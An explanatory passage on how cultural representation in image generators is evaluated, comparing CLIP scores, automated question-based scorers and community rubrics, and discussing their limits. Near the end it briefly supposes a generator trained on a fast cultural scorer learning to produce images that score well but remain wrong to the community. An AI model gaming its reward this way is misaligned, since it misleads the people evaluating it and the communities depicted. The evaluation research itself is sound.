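In the main editing test, the researchers gave a model the same instruction five times in a row, such as to change a picture to represent a traditional house in Nigeria. The CLIP score stayed flat or rose slightly while ratings by people from the country fell sharply, so a developer who relied on CLIP would have missed the decline.

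However, the human rating averaged two scores, one for cultural representation and one for image quality. Repeated editing often reduces image quality, so the fall in the rating does not measure cultural loss alone.

Seo and colleagues also built their own cultural score. A program retrieves relevant text from Wikipedia, one model writes yes-or-no questions from it, and another answers them from the picture. Among an original picture and three edited versions, the highest-scoring picture was the one people chose as best in 73.8% of cases, and the lowest-scoring was the one they chose as worst in 83.7%. Random choice would match 25% of the time. But pictures tended to get worse with each round of editing, so a program that always picked the original as best and the last edit as worst might also have done well.

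In another test, the models had to restyle a picture for a different country. They often changed the colours or added generic symbols but left the clothes and buildings wrong. Pictures for countries other than the US tended to turn into drawings or paintings, while those for the US stayed photographic.

### Newer models, older cultural tests

The general quality of generated images has improved quickly since these studies. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators gave OpenAI's GPT Image 2 an average of 9.10 out of 10, compared with 5.25 for GPT Image 1. *GenOlympiad* (2026) already tests GPT-Image-2.5, on abilities such as lettering and physical consistency.

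Cultural results for models released in 2026 are much scarcer, and overall quality scores are a poor substitute for them. In the CuRe study, Stable Diffusion 3.5 would be expected to win 93% of direct comparisons with version 1.5, based on public voting, but people from the countries depicted rated it 2.99 out of 5 for cultural representation, against 2.72 for the older model. GPT Image 2 may well draw a better snake boat than its predecessor, but its overall score does not establish that. The rubrics are public, so someone from Kerala could check by using them to score ten pictures.

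Some developers test for culture themselves. The tests for *Fanar 2.0*, the Arabic AI system, use an automated judge with 12 criteria, including modest clothing, Islamic context and Arabic cultural alignment. One sample prompt is for an image of an Arab man praying in the desert at sunset. A model could meet every criterion by producing the kind of picture that critics call exotic.

### The case for testing outputs

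Output tests work on closed models. Hellmann could study Sora's historical scenes without knowing anything certain about its training data, and a museum can test any generator it has access to in the same way. The results also reflect the effects of guidance, prompt rewriting and later tuning.

Community-written rubrics also measure the result that matters to the people depicted. The raters who preferred SCoFT's pictures did not need to understand the training method. Data disclosure, by contrast, helps a community only if someone can interpret it and a developer then acts on it.

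Eight out of ten pallanguzhi boards generated by GPT Image-1 met a community's criteria, although outsiders do not know where the model's training images came from. This comes close to a counterexample to the claim that provenance records are necessary, but it covers only one object, and a researcher made the final judgement. OpenAI may also have records that it has not published.

### What a good score leaves out

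The cause of a failed image is rarely clear from the image alone. When Johnson and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 3 for a Chundan Vallam, it produced food and buildings, so for the Indian objects they gave the Stable Diffusion and FLUX models longer prompts written by DALL-E 3. Their example prompt for the Kasavu saree describes one "neatly folded on a rustic wooden table", but the rubric requires visible pleats and drape, so a model that followed the prompt would fail. Someone who saw only the score might blame the training data and add photographs of sarees, even though the prompt caused the failure.

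A rubric that scores one picture at a time also misses a lack of variety. A portrait of an elderly Indian man in a turban may be accurate in every detail, but the problem with the Midjourney pictures was that almost all the portraits looked like that. A test has to compare many pictures from the same prompt to detect this, and the community has to say how much variety it expects.

The rubrics also don't cover subjects outside the tested list. *Going PLACES* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks often took their food, art and festivals from online databases, and collects prompts from local participants instead. This should help with subjects that no database lists, but someone still has to ask each community. Johnson and colleagues concede that their method cannot cover the thousands of communities a general model depicts. A developer could also raise its scores by training on the six published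 objects without improving its images of other drums and boats. Automated scoring makes this easier. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a cultural scorer that takes only about a fifth of a second per picture, which is fast enough to guide training. A generator trained on it could learn to produce images that score well but that the community would still find wrong.

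Some researchers doubt that a score is the right goal. *Back to the Communities* reviewed 27 studies of culture in generative AI and classed only two as community-based evaluations. One of them, by Qadri and colleagues, proposes "thick evaluation", in which participants discuss what a picture means to them and the researchers preserve their disagreements. This suits contested heritage better than a score does, but it is slow, and developers still have to choose between versions of a model.

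Testing a model's outputs cannot show whether anyone consented to the use of the training images. A memorised copy of a museum's photograph could pass every criterion, whatever conditions the museum had set. For restricted heritage, writing the rubric would itself be a problem. A community that shows a mask only at funerals would have to look at generated versions of it and list its correct features, which would give developers instructions for drawing something the community does not want drawn.
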